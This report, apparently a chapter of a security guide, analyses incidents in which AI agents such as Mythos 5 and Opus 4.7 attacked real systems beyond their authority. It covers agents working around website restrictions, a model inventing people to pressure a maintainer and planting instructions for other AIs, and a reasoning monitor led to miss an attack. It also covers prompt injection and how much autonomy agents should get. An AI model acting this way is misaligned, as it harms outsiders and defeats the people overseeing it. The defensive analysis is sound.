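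Mythos 5 also made invalid arguments about whether the maintainer was real. It often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument on this question, and every one favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but their evidence for this is indirect. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives the models' actions.

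Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of a security test, according to Anthropic's assessment of four other incidents in which such tests were accidentally left open to the internet. The model correctly recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. It seems to have attacked because it didn't know it lacked permission. Giving Mythos 5 more information, by contrast, improved its knowledge but did not change its conduct.

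None of the instructions in those four incidents specified which systems the agent could attack. A human tester given such vague instructions ought to ask, but Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption.

An internal Anthropic model stopped its attack after identifying its environment as real. In most reruns it continued the attack, so the good outcome was partly luck.

### Unintended actions on real websites

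These cases all began with an instruction to hack something. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a milder problem on ordinary websites, some run by US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around sites' restrictions, both in tests and while Anthropic's staff were using it. In most cases it met a restriction and found a way past it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations.

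A restriction on a website is a fairly clear sign that the owner doesn't want something done. An agent that treats it as a technical obstacle may be skilled enough to get past it, but it also has enough information to know it should stop. This may be more relevant to a security team than the attack on the open-source project, because even an agent that only collects evidence will meet many such restrictions.

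The cases don't show how often Claude does this. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many times it met a restriction on a live site, including the times it stopped. For its earlier assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of Claude's work and found only the four serious incidents it already knew about. This suggests such incidents are rare overall, but a rate based on all those transcripts could mislead, because the search deliberately included all kinds of work, and in much of it Claude probably had no chance to attack a stranger. AISI's result of 9 runs out of 43 is a better guide to what Mythos 5 does with a hard hacking task, an open connection and no stated limits.

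### Safeguards, harm and newer models

Similar incidents are much less likely with the public version of a model. The models in AISI's July test lacked the filters that come with public versions, and Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, would have blocked the three main incidents in its own assessment.

A filter that blocks attacks is less reassuring for a security team that wants an agent to run exploits. It would also block much of an authorised penetration test, so the testers would want to loosen it. The filter also does not change what the model attempts, only whether the attempt succeeds.

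The reported harm was also small. AISI found no evidence that the July actions harmed anyone, though it credits the people who intervened. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Anthropic's own incidents went further, with Opus 4.7 downloading user data in bulk from the real company and deleting records, and Mythos 5 getting into a security vendor's database.

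Newer models from Anthropic have attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking task and a clearly described target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
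| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, while the attack rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32% for its successors. GPT-5.5's 0% is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because the model mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping. A more skilled model that made decisions the same way might have attacked.

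GPT-6 Astra might be more careful on the real internet than its 32% suggests, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included the correct statement that its tools' results were fabricated. Still, the targets it attacked were outside its instructions even within the simulation.

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models could have a similar explanation, since these models are much better at recognising tests. However, only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included any mention of a possible test. AISI can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct rather than from recognising the test. Anthropic attributes more of it to training, and found that adding exercises in good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a test the model hadn't trained on.

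In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30% of attempts, whereas AISI had measured 1% and 0.3% for the same two models. The rate for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replication was about 80%. The tests differ in several ways, and Anthropic's task had no solution within the stated limits. A security team therefore can't assume that a low rate from one test will hold for its own tasks, especially when a task turns out to be impossible.

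### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Even a well-behaved agent could make the wrong decision if someone deceived it about what it was allowed to do. A security agent spends much of its time reading text that an attacker may have written, including emails, file names, web pages and logs. Such text can contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

Suppose an agent is investigating the office computer an intruder has taken over at the hospital. The intruder has left a note in a file saying that the computer is part of an approved security test and that the agent should close the alert. The agent's language model receives both the hospital's instructions and the file's contents as text, and has to work out which has authority. If it gets this wrong, the intruder has influenced the agent's verdict on the break-in. A different note might say that a neighbouring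 company's server belongs to the hospital and needs testing too. If the agent believed this and tested the server, it would be using the hospital's authority for the intruder's purposes, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has demonstrated that text can steer an agent in this way. AISI's July test provided further evidence from the live internet, where one agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and other things it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. The agent that wrote the messages had no authority over the agents that read them, though it wasn't an enemy. Mythos 5 also planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might carry them out.

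Claims about permission are harder to check than claims about code, which an agent can often test by running the program. If a note says that the owner has agreed to an attack, the agent can't confirm it by experimenting on the computer. The spies who used Claude in 2025 exploited this by telling it that they worked for legitimate security firms. A more capable model might notice more inconsistencies in such a story, but a short, plausible lie may not contain any.

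### Limits outside the model

AISI (2026) concluded from its investigation that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The same should apply when a security team gives an agent real work. If the hospital wants an agent to attack the test copy of its laboratory server, it can route all the agent's connections through a gateway, a separate program that drops every connection to an address not on its approved list. The gateway checks only the address, so a bad argument or a planted note can't change what it blocks. The hospital should keep the list where the agent can't edit it, and give the agent login details that work only on the test copy.

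Such a limit would have stopped Opus 4.7 even though the model had misunderstood its task, because the real company's address would not have been on the list. But the list has to be strict. AISI allowed internet access for downloading tools, and agents used the same access to contact strangers. The hospital could download the tools itself and put them on the test network, which would need no outside connection.

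A second AI model that watches the agent may be a weaker barrier, depending on what it reads. Anthropic assessed that one monitor it tried, which reviews an agent's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught these behaviours reliably in its tests. Even so, a monitor has to judge each case rather than just compare two addresses, as the gateway does.

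The hospital should still write the limits into the agent's instructions, because a prohibition takes almost no effort to add and greatly reduced attacks in AISI's replay. But if an agent violated it 12% of the time, a team that ran 20 such jobs would expect two or three attacks on outsiders, so the prohibition should not be the only protection.

### Narrow scope and unclear cases

The gateway can enforce only the limits someone has set. For the search page, the hospital might authorise the agent to attack one test server between one and five in the morning and to read and alter the records of imaginary patients. It would forbid the agent from contacting any other computer or any person. The hospital should also tell the agent that finding no working exploit is an acceptable result. That gives it a permitted way to finish if the task is impossible, although the agent may not always take it.

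The time limit matters because long tasks give an agent more opportunities to drift from its assignment. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated as it got further into the task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for "recurrent authorization", along with gradual deployment and live monitoring, because some of the most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic started using the model internally. If the hospital's permission expired after four hours, somebody would have to review what the agent had done before it could continue.

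No list can cover every case. The agent might discover that the search page sends results to a billing company's server and that the same flaw may exist there. The hospital uses this server but doesn't own it, and its contract might not allow tests. A person should decide what happens next, as US officials must when a private company proposes to break into a foreign criminal group's systems. The hospital can't count on the agent to notice that a decision is needed, so the gateway should refuse the connection, send the request to a member of staff, and keep the connection blocked unless someone approves it.

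Whoever handles the request should read the contract and call the billing company rather than rely on the agent's explanation, because the agent may have misread the situation or somebody may have planted the text it is relying on. Checking could take a day, but the delay does little harm in a planned test, whereas the hospital couldn't undo a break-in at another company. Meanwhile, the agent can run hundreds of exploits against the test copy without asking anyone.

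## Analogies for AI judgement

When the hospital routes an agent's connections through a gateway, it treats the agent as something that might misunderstand its task or be deceived. Others in security, including officials and engineers, have compared AI to junior staff, a trained soldier, an autopilot and a brain without a body. Each comparison implies something about how the system fails and how far people should rely on it, and a listener who likes the comparison can easily accept both implications without asking for evidence.

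### Junior staff and students

A manager who calls an AI system an intern usually means it is quick and useful but makes beginners' mistakes, so somebody senior should check its work and give it more freedom as it improves. Lt. Gen. Eubank of Army Cyber Command takes roughly this view. In October 2026 he said the command treats each agent "just like a human operator, so they are basic", according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Staff check an agent's work, retrain it and loosen its limits as it learns.

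Comparing an AI system to an intern is accurate about local knowledge. A new analyst wouldn't know that a university's students routinely set up private tunnels, and the university's AI assistant didn't know either. The comparison is out of date about skill, though. No intern could break into the hardened network that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised, and the senior colleague who checks such work may be less skilled than the AI.

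Comparing an AI model to a junior analyst is most misleading about how errors add up. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each have a junior analyst who misjudges one alert in 20, and a routine software update sets off the same alert at all of them. About 50 analysts mistake it for an attack and disconnect a server, and neighbouring hospitals can take their patients. If all 1,000 hospitals instead use copies of one model that misjudges one kind of alert in 20, the copies handle the other 19 kinds correctly, but when an update sets off the misjudged kind, they disconnect a server at every hospital on the same morning. The average across the 20 kinds is still 50 mistakes per alert, but because the mistakes all happen at once, no neighbouring hospital can take the patients.

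Real copies are less uniform than this. They work with different instructions and data. Even when conditions were similar, in the July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in only about a fifth of its runs. Still, its invalid arguments about whether its target was real all favoured continuing the attack. A group of interns would probably have made some mistakes that favoured stopping.

Interns and models also learn differently. An intern who disconnects the wrong server will remember it. A correction in one conversation doesn't change the underlying model, so the lesson lasts only if somebody stores it for later use or retrains the model. Every copy can then use the lesson, whereas each intern has to be taught separately.

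A less flattering analogy is that "AI is a lot like a mediocre grad student." Steve Leonard, a former military strategist who teaches, quotes this line from an unnamed speaker in an article for ClearanceJobs. Leonard had seen AI help weaker students a little and lower the strongest students' results by as much as a full grade. But the article rejects the comparison because a graduate student should have some critical thought and practical wisdom, and Leonard thinks AI has none. Leonard also fears that the more people think of AI as human, the more of their thinking they will hand over to it. The article instead compares AI to a table saw, which is powerful, dangerous without its guards, and not to blame if a table leg wobbles.

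Comparing AI to a saw works well for accountability. In one of Leonard's cases, at least 20 of a research paper's 61 references did not exist, and a co-author resigned as associate dean. The comparison describes AI errors poorly, because a saw doesn't choose what to cut, whereas Mythos 5 invented several people to put pressure on a programmer. Leonard's warning about treating AI as human is plausible, but the examples don't establish it, since people also follow a satellite navigation system down the wrong road without believing it is a person.

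"Mediocre" is the least accurate part of the student comparison, because AI systems' work is much more uneven than the word suggests. If the work were consistently middling, a supervisor could learn to discount it by about the same amount each time.

### A soldier trained to a work role

DefenseScoop quotes Eubank as saying that his task force trains agents for work roles "to the same standard that humans get trained". The comparison suggests that an agent that qualifies as a host analyst should be about as reliable as a soldier with the same qualification, and could have similar freedom.

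A soldier's certificate is useful because it predicts performance on tasks that weren't in the exam. Suppose a role involves 200 tasks and the exam tests 20 of them, chosen at random. A candidate who would fail 25 of the 200 still has about a 6% chance of a perfect score. If the candidate is a soldier, those 25 are probably among the hardest tasks, because people who can do difficult work can usually do the easy work too. An officer can therefore guess which tasks not to assign to the soldier, but an AI system's 25 failures could be on almost any of the 200 tasks, including easy ones.

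Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

XBOW found something similar in security work. It asked models whether a given script could run without affecting the target website. Mythos Preview was right in 77.8% of cases, compared with 81.2% for the older Claude Opus 4.6, although it was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1%, but Ziegler considers that comparison less fair because XBOW had tuned its instructions for Haiku. XBOW had also chosen borderline cases. Even so, if the two skills went together in models as they do in people, Mythos Preview should also have been better than Opus 4.6 at recognising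 a dangerous script.

AI skills are correlated to some extent, since newer models are better than older ones at most things. Nichols notes that in 2023 models had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert four minutes, and that by August 2026 the figure had passed 16 hours. But a commander can't use an average like this to predict which short task the agent will fail.

Nichols would therefore qualify agents task by task, under commanders who own all the risk. This applies the comparison better than certifying an agent for a whole role would. But Nichols's own experience of commanding agents comes from a hobby, in which dozens of them run in a Maryland basement and try to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. Their mistakes can lose money but can't shut down a hospital's laboratory.

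A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US government with intelligence from maps and images, reaches a similar conclusion in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. The article draws a comparison with a film in which a torpedo sinks the submarine that fired it because the captain had switched off its safety features. It asks officials to accredit models for specific uses instead of declaring them safe for government in general, and argues that the most accurate AI is the safest. Accuracy does make an AI that misidentifies targets safer, but Mythos 5 attacked even though it usually answered correctly that its attack would harm a real person.

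Eubank reported in October that none of the command's agents had strayed, and credited the command's "tight framework". This is good evidence for the framework but weaker evidence about what the agents would do with fewer limits, which the command needs to know before it loosens the framework.

An agent's certificate can also become invalid sooner than a soldier's. Eubank said that after a mistake, an agent is taught the right way and "re-trains itself". But retraining can change a model's behaviour on tasks it used to do well, whereas a soldier who relearns one task seldom gets worse at another. The command would therefore need to repeat the whole exam, not only the question the agent got wrong.

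### The autopilot

"We fly planes on autopilot, we land on autopilot," Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, then head of Army Cyber Command, said in May 2023. "This is not scary to run a network in an automated way." *US cyber leaders look to AI to augment network activities* (Demarest, 2023) reports that she wanted automation to spot unusual data and find intruders sooner. She was not describing today's agents, which can plan and carry out an attack.

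Engineers test an autopilot across a defined range of conditions, called its envelope. It rarely fails within that range, but when conditions fall outside it, the autopilot may disconnect, sound an alarm and leave the pilots to fly. Someone who compares an AI system to an autopilot would therefore rely heavily on the AI and keep a trained person nearby.

This advice is reasonable for fixed procedures, such as quarantining a file that matches known malware, but it fits language models less well. A hospital's network changes whenever someone installs a machine or hires a nurse, so earlier tests may not cover its current state. A model that has reached the limit of its knowledge also doesn't reliably indicate this, and may produce another fluent answer instead.

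A bigger difference is that an autopilot seldom has an opponent. Suppose an aircraft has three airspeed sensors and each fails once in 1,000 flights. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors will fail together on only about three flights in a million, so the autopilot can usually rely on the two that agree. An intruder who controls an office computer may be able to falsify every log it writes. All the evidence from that computer then fails at once, when the intruder chooses, and a test of ordinary failures would give no warning. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs, predicted that an opponent of a military AI system may corrupt its data or change the problem to one it can't solve.

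Aircraft also face some of this danger, because people sometimes broadcast false satellite-navigation signals, which is another reason to keep pilots on board.

### The brain without a body

In May 2026 Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, wrote of Mythos Preview that "a model is a brain without a body". In his analogy, reading source code mostly needs the brain, but testing a live website needs "a body whose skill and control can match the brain's power". The body is the set of tools the model uses to interact with the site, and XBOW sells such tools.

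Axios reported the remark differently, saying that models work best with a human "whose skill and control can match the brain's power". The difference matters to a security team with a limited budget, which should buy tools under Ziegler's version and hire experts under the Axios version. Although Ziegler was not making the point that experts help, Axios had other evidence for it. Early users got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings.

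Ziegler's version implies that the model reasons well and goes wrong mainly because it can't try things out. The evidence supports this for finding and confirming flaws. In XBOW's own tests, access to the live site helped more than access to the source code, and the models that compromised AISI's hardest network had tools but no human help.

The evidence is much less reassuring when the model itself, the "brain" in this analogy, is at fault. Judging whether a script is safe to run depends on the model alone, and Mythos Preview got more than a fifth of XBOW's borderline cases wrong. In the July 2026 test, Mythos 5 used its tools and internet connection, the "body", to attack a stranger's project. More capable tools would have made that decision more harmful.

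### The confused deputy

Like the agent that believes a planted note, an ordinary program can be a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its authority. Suppose the hospital's printing program is allowed to write to the billing records because it charges departments for paper. A user who has no access to those records asks the program to save a document under the billing file's name, and the program overwrites the file. The program ran correctly, but it used its own permission for a request that should have depended on the user's.

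Programmers can fix that flaw by making the program check the user's permission before it saves. They can fix the flaw in the hospital's search page, which allows an attack called SQL injection, by sending the query and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent remedy. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model firmly separates the instructions from the material. Developers can train a model to give priority to its real instructions, or mark which text is data. Both make an attack harder, but neither creates a boundary that the model can't cross, so the paper's author, David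 C, calls language models "inherently confusable".

Of the comparisons here, this one supports the least reliance on AI. A team should assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can use, and ask what the worst result would be. David C favours limits that don't depend on a language model, and quotes a rule for setting them: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

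The rule is too strict for some security work. An agent that responds to break-ins has to read logs that the intruder may have written. Under this rule it could then do nothing, because the hospital wouldn't let the intruder do anything. The hospital could instead have one model read the logs and allow it to return only the name of a computer and a verdict, while a separate program with fixed limits decides whether to disconnect that computer. The intruder might still cause a wrong verdict, but couldn't make the model delete the patient records. If the hospital can't tolerate a wrong verdict, the task may not suit a language model, as David C advises.

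The confused deputy comparison is incomplete because the deputy is an innocent party, whereas nobody tricked Mythos 5 into writing malicious code. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026), written after an OpenAI system accidentally broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, offers a better comparison for such cases. It compares agents to insiders, who already have legitimate login details and can improvise. A team that thinks of an agent this way will restrict its access and monitor its actions, whether or not anyone has deceived it.

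In *Don't Anoint the Agents*, Trent (2026) uses "deputies" for the opposite attitude, warning teams not to trust agents like deputies just because they sound confident and work fast. A team that hears its agent called a deputy should find out which sense the speaker means.

### Prediction and judgement

Most of these comparisons assume that AI is good at one part of a decision and people at another. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) gives the best-known account of this division. It defines prediction as filling in missing information and judgement as deciding what each outcome is worth. For example, an AI might predict a 20% chance that an intruder controls a certain computer. Deciding whether that is enough to disconnect the computer takes judgement, because the same risk may justify disconnecting a receptionist's computer but not one that surgeons are using.

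Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A decision needs data, prediction, judgement and action.
2. AI makes prediction cheaper.
3. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread increases the demand for butter.
4. In war, reliable data is scarce and people disagree about aims, so judgement is hard to specify in advance.
5. Therefore, AI makes human judgement more important in war.

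This isn't an argument against all automation. If people can define exactly when an action is right, one act of judgement can cover thousands of cases. Their 2020 essay sorts tasks by how much data exists and how difficult the judgement is. Applied to security, the scheme might look like this:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined judgement** | Quarantine known malware: automate | Disable accounts that log in from abroad, without travel records: automation is risky |
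| **Difficult judgement** | Choose which of 1,000 flaws to patch first: AI and people together | Decide whether to attack a foreign group's server: people |

The risky case needs attention because it looks easy. The rule for foreign logins is clear, and a program will apply it even to a radiologist logging in from a conference abroad.

The second premise describes the AI of 2022 better than AI today. A current model can predict whether an intruder is in the laboratory server, and it can also compare the harm of a stolen record with the harm of a delayed transplant and recommend waiting. The model may only be predicting what a sensible person would say, but if its predictions are good enough, they can substitute for human judgement, as margarine can for butter. The argument about bread and butter then no longer works, because cheaper bread does little to raise the price of butter when people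 can buy cheap margarine instead.

In the extracts that OODA Loop reproduces, Goldfarb and Lindsay call their model of decisions "agnostic about implementation", so technology could in principle perform any part of a decision, including judgement. OODA Loop also repeats their question about when people will automate judgement, or whether some components of it can't be automated. By contrast, Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts but maintains that it "cannot be relied on for judgment". Brenner also points out that the data needed to foresee a surprise is often missing or false, although that is a problem for human judgement too.

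Models have a mixed record at weighing aims. XBOW found that Mythos Preview tended to apply a safety rule literally, where Opus 4.6 followed its intent. So some models can do this, but a newer model isn't necessarily better at it.

Even perfect judgement would not give a model the authority to decide. Suppose a model had correctly predicted every past decision by the hospital's director. If the director then chose differently from the model's forecast, the staff should follow the director, because the forecast was only a prediction of the director's choice. The director may tell an agent to act on its forecasts, but the director is then choosing how much to delegate and is responsible for that choice.

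### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished judgement from what AI does, which Smith called reckoning, or calculating with representations the system receives. In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2019), Smith argued that judgement also requires a commitment to the world those representations describe. A system with judgement must tell appearance from reality, treat reality as the authority, and care about getting it right because it has something to lose. Smith concluded that AI systems care about nothing and therefore only reckon.

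Smith gives the example of a coffee cup that seems to jump two inches into the air. Because cups don't jump, anyone who saw this would suspect that they had blinked or that someone had bumped the desk. Security analysts need the same habit of doubting what they see before they accept it. When a search of the logs finds nothing, a good analyst wonders whether it covered the wrong machine, but many of the triage agents in Tsegai and colleagues' test took the empty result as a sign that nothing had happened.

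Yet the same researchers' AIDA system missed far fewer attacks, helped by a rule about empty searches and a second agent that argued against the first. Neither required the system to care about anything, so some of what Smith called judgement may be a matter of good procedure.

Smith imagines a child left in charge during a disaster who protests, "But I did everything you said!" Smith argues that no list of instructions covers everything that matters, so when something unforeseen happens, only someone who cares about the result will look beyond the list. Mythos Preview's preference for the letter of the rules resembles the child's defence. Mythos 5's attack is even better evidence for Smith's argument, because the model could represent the harm correctly without this changing what it did.

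The newer Claude models almost never attacked in AISI's scenarios, but they may have learned to imitate care, or some of them may have recognised that they were being tested. A hospital doesn't need to know whether anything matters to a model if the model reliably acts as though it does. But the hospital can establish that reliability only for situations like those in the tests, and Smith's argument is about situations unlike them.

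In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that Smith's claim is still true of current systems. She counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and fluent conversation as reckoning. That is consistent with Smith's definition, but it makes the distinction between reckoning and judgement less useful for deciding what to delegate. If every success counts as reckoning, none can show that a machine has judgement, and a security team can't use the theory to predict which tasks the machine will fail.

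Smith was also describing people at their best. An analyst who approves the 200th request of a shift without reading it isn't exercising judgement either. Mitchell quotes Smith's fears that people would rely on reckoning where they need judgement, and that they would come to expect only reckoning from each other. Giving analysts a queue of 200 approvals is likely to lead to the second.

### Which comparison for which decision

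A team chooses badly if it picks one comparison for a whole product, because the same agent can be a superb code reader and an unsafe holder of passwords. Each of these is useful for a particular decision:

| Decision | Comparison | Reliance it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm a flaw | Brain without a body | Accept findings that a test has confirmed |
| Rate a flaw or judge an alert | Junior analyst, for local knowledge only | Supply the missing facts, and check verdicts that depend on them |
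| Give an agent a new kind of task | Soldier's certificate, task by task | Allow only tested tasks, and retest after every change |
| Carry out a fixed containment step | Autopilot | Let it run within tested limits |
| Set an agent's permissions | Confused deputy, plus the insider | Grant only powers whose misuse the hospital could survive |
| Answer for the result | Table saw | Hold people responsible |

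When an agent combines several of these decisions, the limits on what it may do should be based on the confused deputy analogy. An agent that reads a suspicious email and then disables an account may do the disabling as dependably as an autopilot, but whoever wrote the email may have chosen the account.

None of these comparisons helps with deciding whether to break into someone else's system. An agent needs permission from someone entitled to give it, just as an intern, a qualified soldier or a brilliant hacker would.

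## How reliable a system must be before it decides alone

How reliable an AI system must be before it acts alone depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, so comparing the system to an intern or an autopilot won't settle the question. Suppose a system sorts a hospital's alerts, and 27% of those it passes on are real attacks. That can be enough to let it disconnect a laptop without asking anyone, while even 90% can be too low for a domain controller.

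### When acting is better than doing nothing

Let p be the chance that an alert is a real attack. Let L be the loss that acting prevents if the attack is real, after subtracting the disruption that acting causes. Let D be the damage from acting on a false alert. If the system acts, the average loss is (1 − p) × D. If it does nothing, the average loss is p × L. Acting is therefore better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × D, which works out as:

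p > D ÷ (L + D)

Suppose that acting on a real attack saves the hospital $100,000, and that disconnecting a nurse's laptop by mistake costs $2,000 in lost work. The hospital should disconnect the laptop if the probability of a real attack is above 2,000 ÷ 102,000, or about 2%. Disconnecting is worthwhile even if 97 out of 100 such alerts are false, because stopping one attack saves as much as 50 mistakes cost. If isolating a domain controller by mistake costs $300,000, because nobody can log in, the threshold is 300,000 ÷ 400,000, or 75%. When the probability of a real attack is 27%, acting is better than doing nothing for the laptop but not for the domain controller.

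These amounts are invented, and a real hospital would have to guess at its own, but a rough guess may be enough. If L were ten times larger or smaller, the laptop's threshold would be 0.2% or 17%, both below 27%. The domain controller's threshold would be 23% or 97%, and 27% falls between them, so the right decision for the domain controller depends on an estimate of L that the hospital may not be able to make.

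A hospital can also lower the threshold by making mistakes cheaper. If a 30-minute block stops the intruder just as well and costs only $200 when the alert is false, the laptop's threshold falls to 0.2%.

The formula uses average costs, which can hide a rare disaster. An outage that usually costs $100,000 but has a 1% chance of costing $20 million averages about $300,000. A hospital that couldn't survive the $20 million loss should require more than 75%. The formula also applies only if the hospital is entitled to take the risk, and it isn't when the computer belongs to another company.

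### Why no accuracy figure fits every decision

Vendors often advertise accuracy, which is different from p. The hospital's AI keeps 95% of the real alerts it receives and dismisses 95% of the false ones, so a vendor could fairly call it 95% accurate. But about 2% of the alerts it receives are real, so p is only 27% for those it passes on. If half the alerts in the queue were real, the same AI would have a p of 95%.

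For p to reach 75% in the hospital's own queue, the AI would have to dismiss 99.4% of the day's 1,000 false alerts instead of 95%, letting only 6 through. A rule that an AI may act once it is 95% accurate would therefore be stricter than necessary for the laptop and much too lax for the domain controller.

### When a reviewer is worth having

A system that does better than nothing might still do worse than a system with a person checking it. Suppose that a reviewer must approve each action, catches 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. Each review takes ten minutes and costs $15. If the attack is real, the intruder does $2,000 of damage during those ten minutes. At a p of 27%, the average loss per alert is:

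| Action | Damage if wrong | Never act | System acts alone | Person approves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a laptop | $2,000 | $27,000 | $1,460 | $2,020 |
| Disconnect a file server | $20,000 | $27,000 | $14,600 | $3,340 |
| Isolate a domain controller | $300,000 | $27,000 | $219,000 | $23,800 |

Review makes the laptop decision worse. Of the $2,020, $1,350 is the average loss from real attacks that the reviewer mistakes for false alerts (27% × 5% × $100,000). The reviewer prevents most of the wrong disconnections, but these cost little. For the file server, review is clearly the best choice.

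For the domain controller, review is only slightly better than never acting. If the reviewer caught 80% of the wrong actions instead of 90%, only 64% of the approved actions would be right. That is below the 75% threshold, so the hospital would do better never to isolate the domain controller on such an alert, even with approval.

The general rule follows from what review saves and costs. Let k be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, r the share of right actions that they reject, w the damage during the wait and c the cost of their time. Review saves kD on each false alert. It costs rL + (1 − r)w on each real one, and c on every alert. Letting the system act alone is better than review when:

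p > (kD − c) ÷ (kD + rL + (1 − r)w)

A similar calculation shows when even a reviewed action is worse than none. With the figures above, the hospital should do the following:

| Action | Never act if p is below | Have a person approve if p is | Let the system act alone if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a laptop | 0.2% | 0.2% to 21% | 21% |
| Disconnect a file server | 2% | 2% to 72% | 72% |
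| Isolate a domain controller | 24% | 24% to 97.5% | 97.5% |

The last column gives the reliance threshold, the level above which the system does better acting alone than working with a reviewer or doing nothing. The threshold depends on the reviewer as well as the system. If nobody can look at an alert for four hours at night, and an intruder does $60,000 of damage in that time, the file server's threshold falls from 72% to 22%. The same AI should then ask for approval by day and act alone at night.

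How many mistakes a reviewer catches depends partly on whether they know anything the system doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines an AI's advice with their own evidence. If the person combines them perfectly, the AI alone is never the better choice, because the person always adds something. But when the person and the AI share some evidence, the person may count it twice, an error known as correlation neglect, and in the model a capable enough AI then does better alone than with the person. The AI has to be better than the person by some margin if the evidence overlaps moderately, but any advantage is enough if it overlaps heavily.

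An analyst who reads the same logs as the AI has much the same evidence, but one who phones the radiologist adds new evidence. Even an analyst who reasoned perfectly would take time, so the hospital might still let the system decide alone what to do about the laptop.

The hospital should also consider whether to have an analyst read the alerts that the AI dismisses. About one in 950 is real, so each dismissal costs about $105 on average. If an analyst can read an alert for $15 and usually recognises an attack, reading them all would save money. But if each attack sets off ten alerts and any one of them would reveal it, the average cost of a dismissal falls to about $10, and reading them all would cost more than it saved.

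### The 70% finding

In 2007, the researchers Wickens and Dixon looked for a reliability threshold by combining the results of experiments in which people did a task with and without an imperfect automatic aid. They concluded that an aid less than about 70% reliable is more likely to worsen people's performance than improve it.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes the method and repeats the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon used 35 comparisons from 16 studies. They scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no clear difference. A few comparisons between several aids scored 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

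Those scores treat a slight improvement and an enormous one alike, so Rein and colleagues measured the size of each effect instead. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which were in the original 16. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. The tasks and the kinds of error differed a great deal, as some of the results show:

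| Task | Aid's reliability | Change in performance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Flying an aircraft, with many false alarms | 60% | −2.2 and −2.4 |
| Flying an aircraft, with many misses | 60% | −1.0 and +0.4 |
| Operating drones | 64% | −0.4 to −0.8 |
| Searching artificial images | 67% | +2.9 and +3.2 |
| Screening luggage | 78% | +0.6 to +2.5 |
| Searching artificial images, in another study | 95% | +5.8 and +6.5 |

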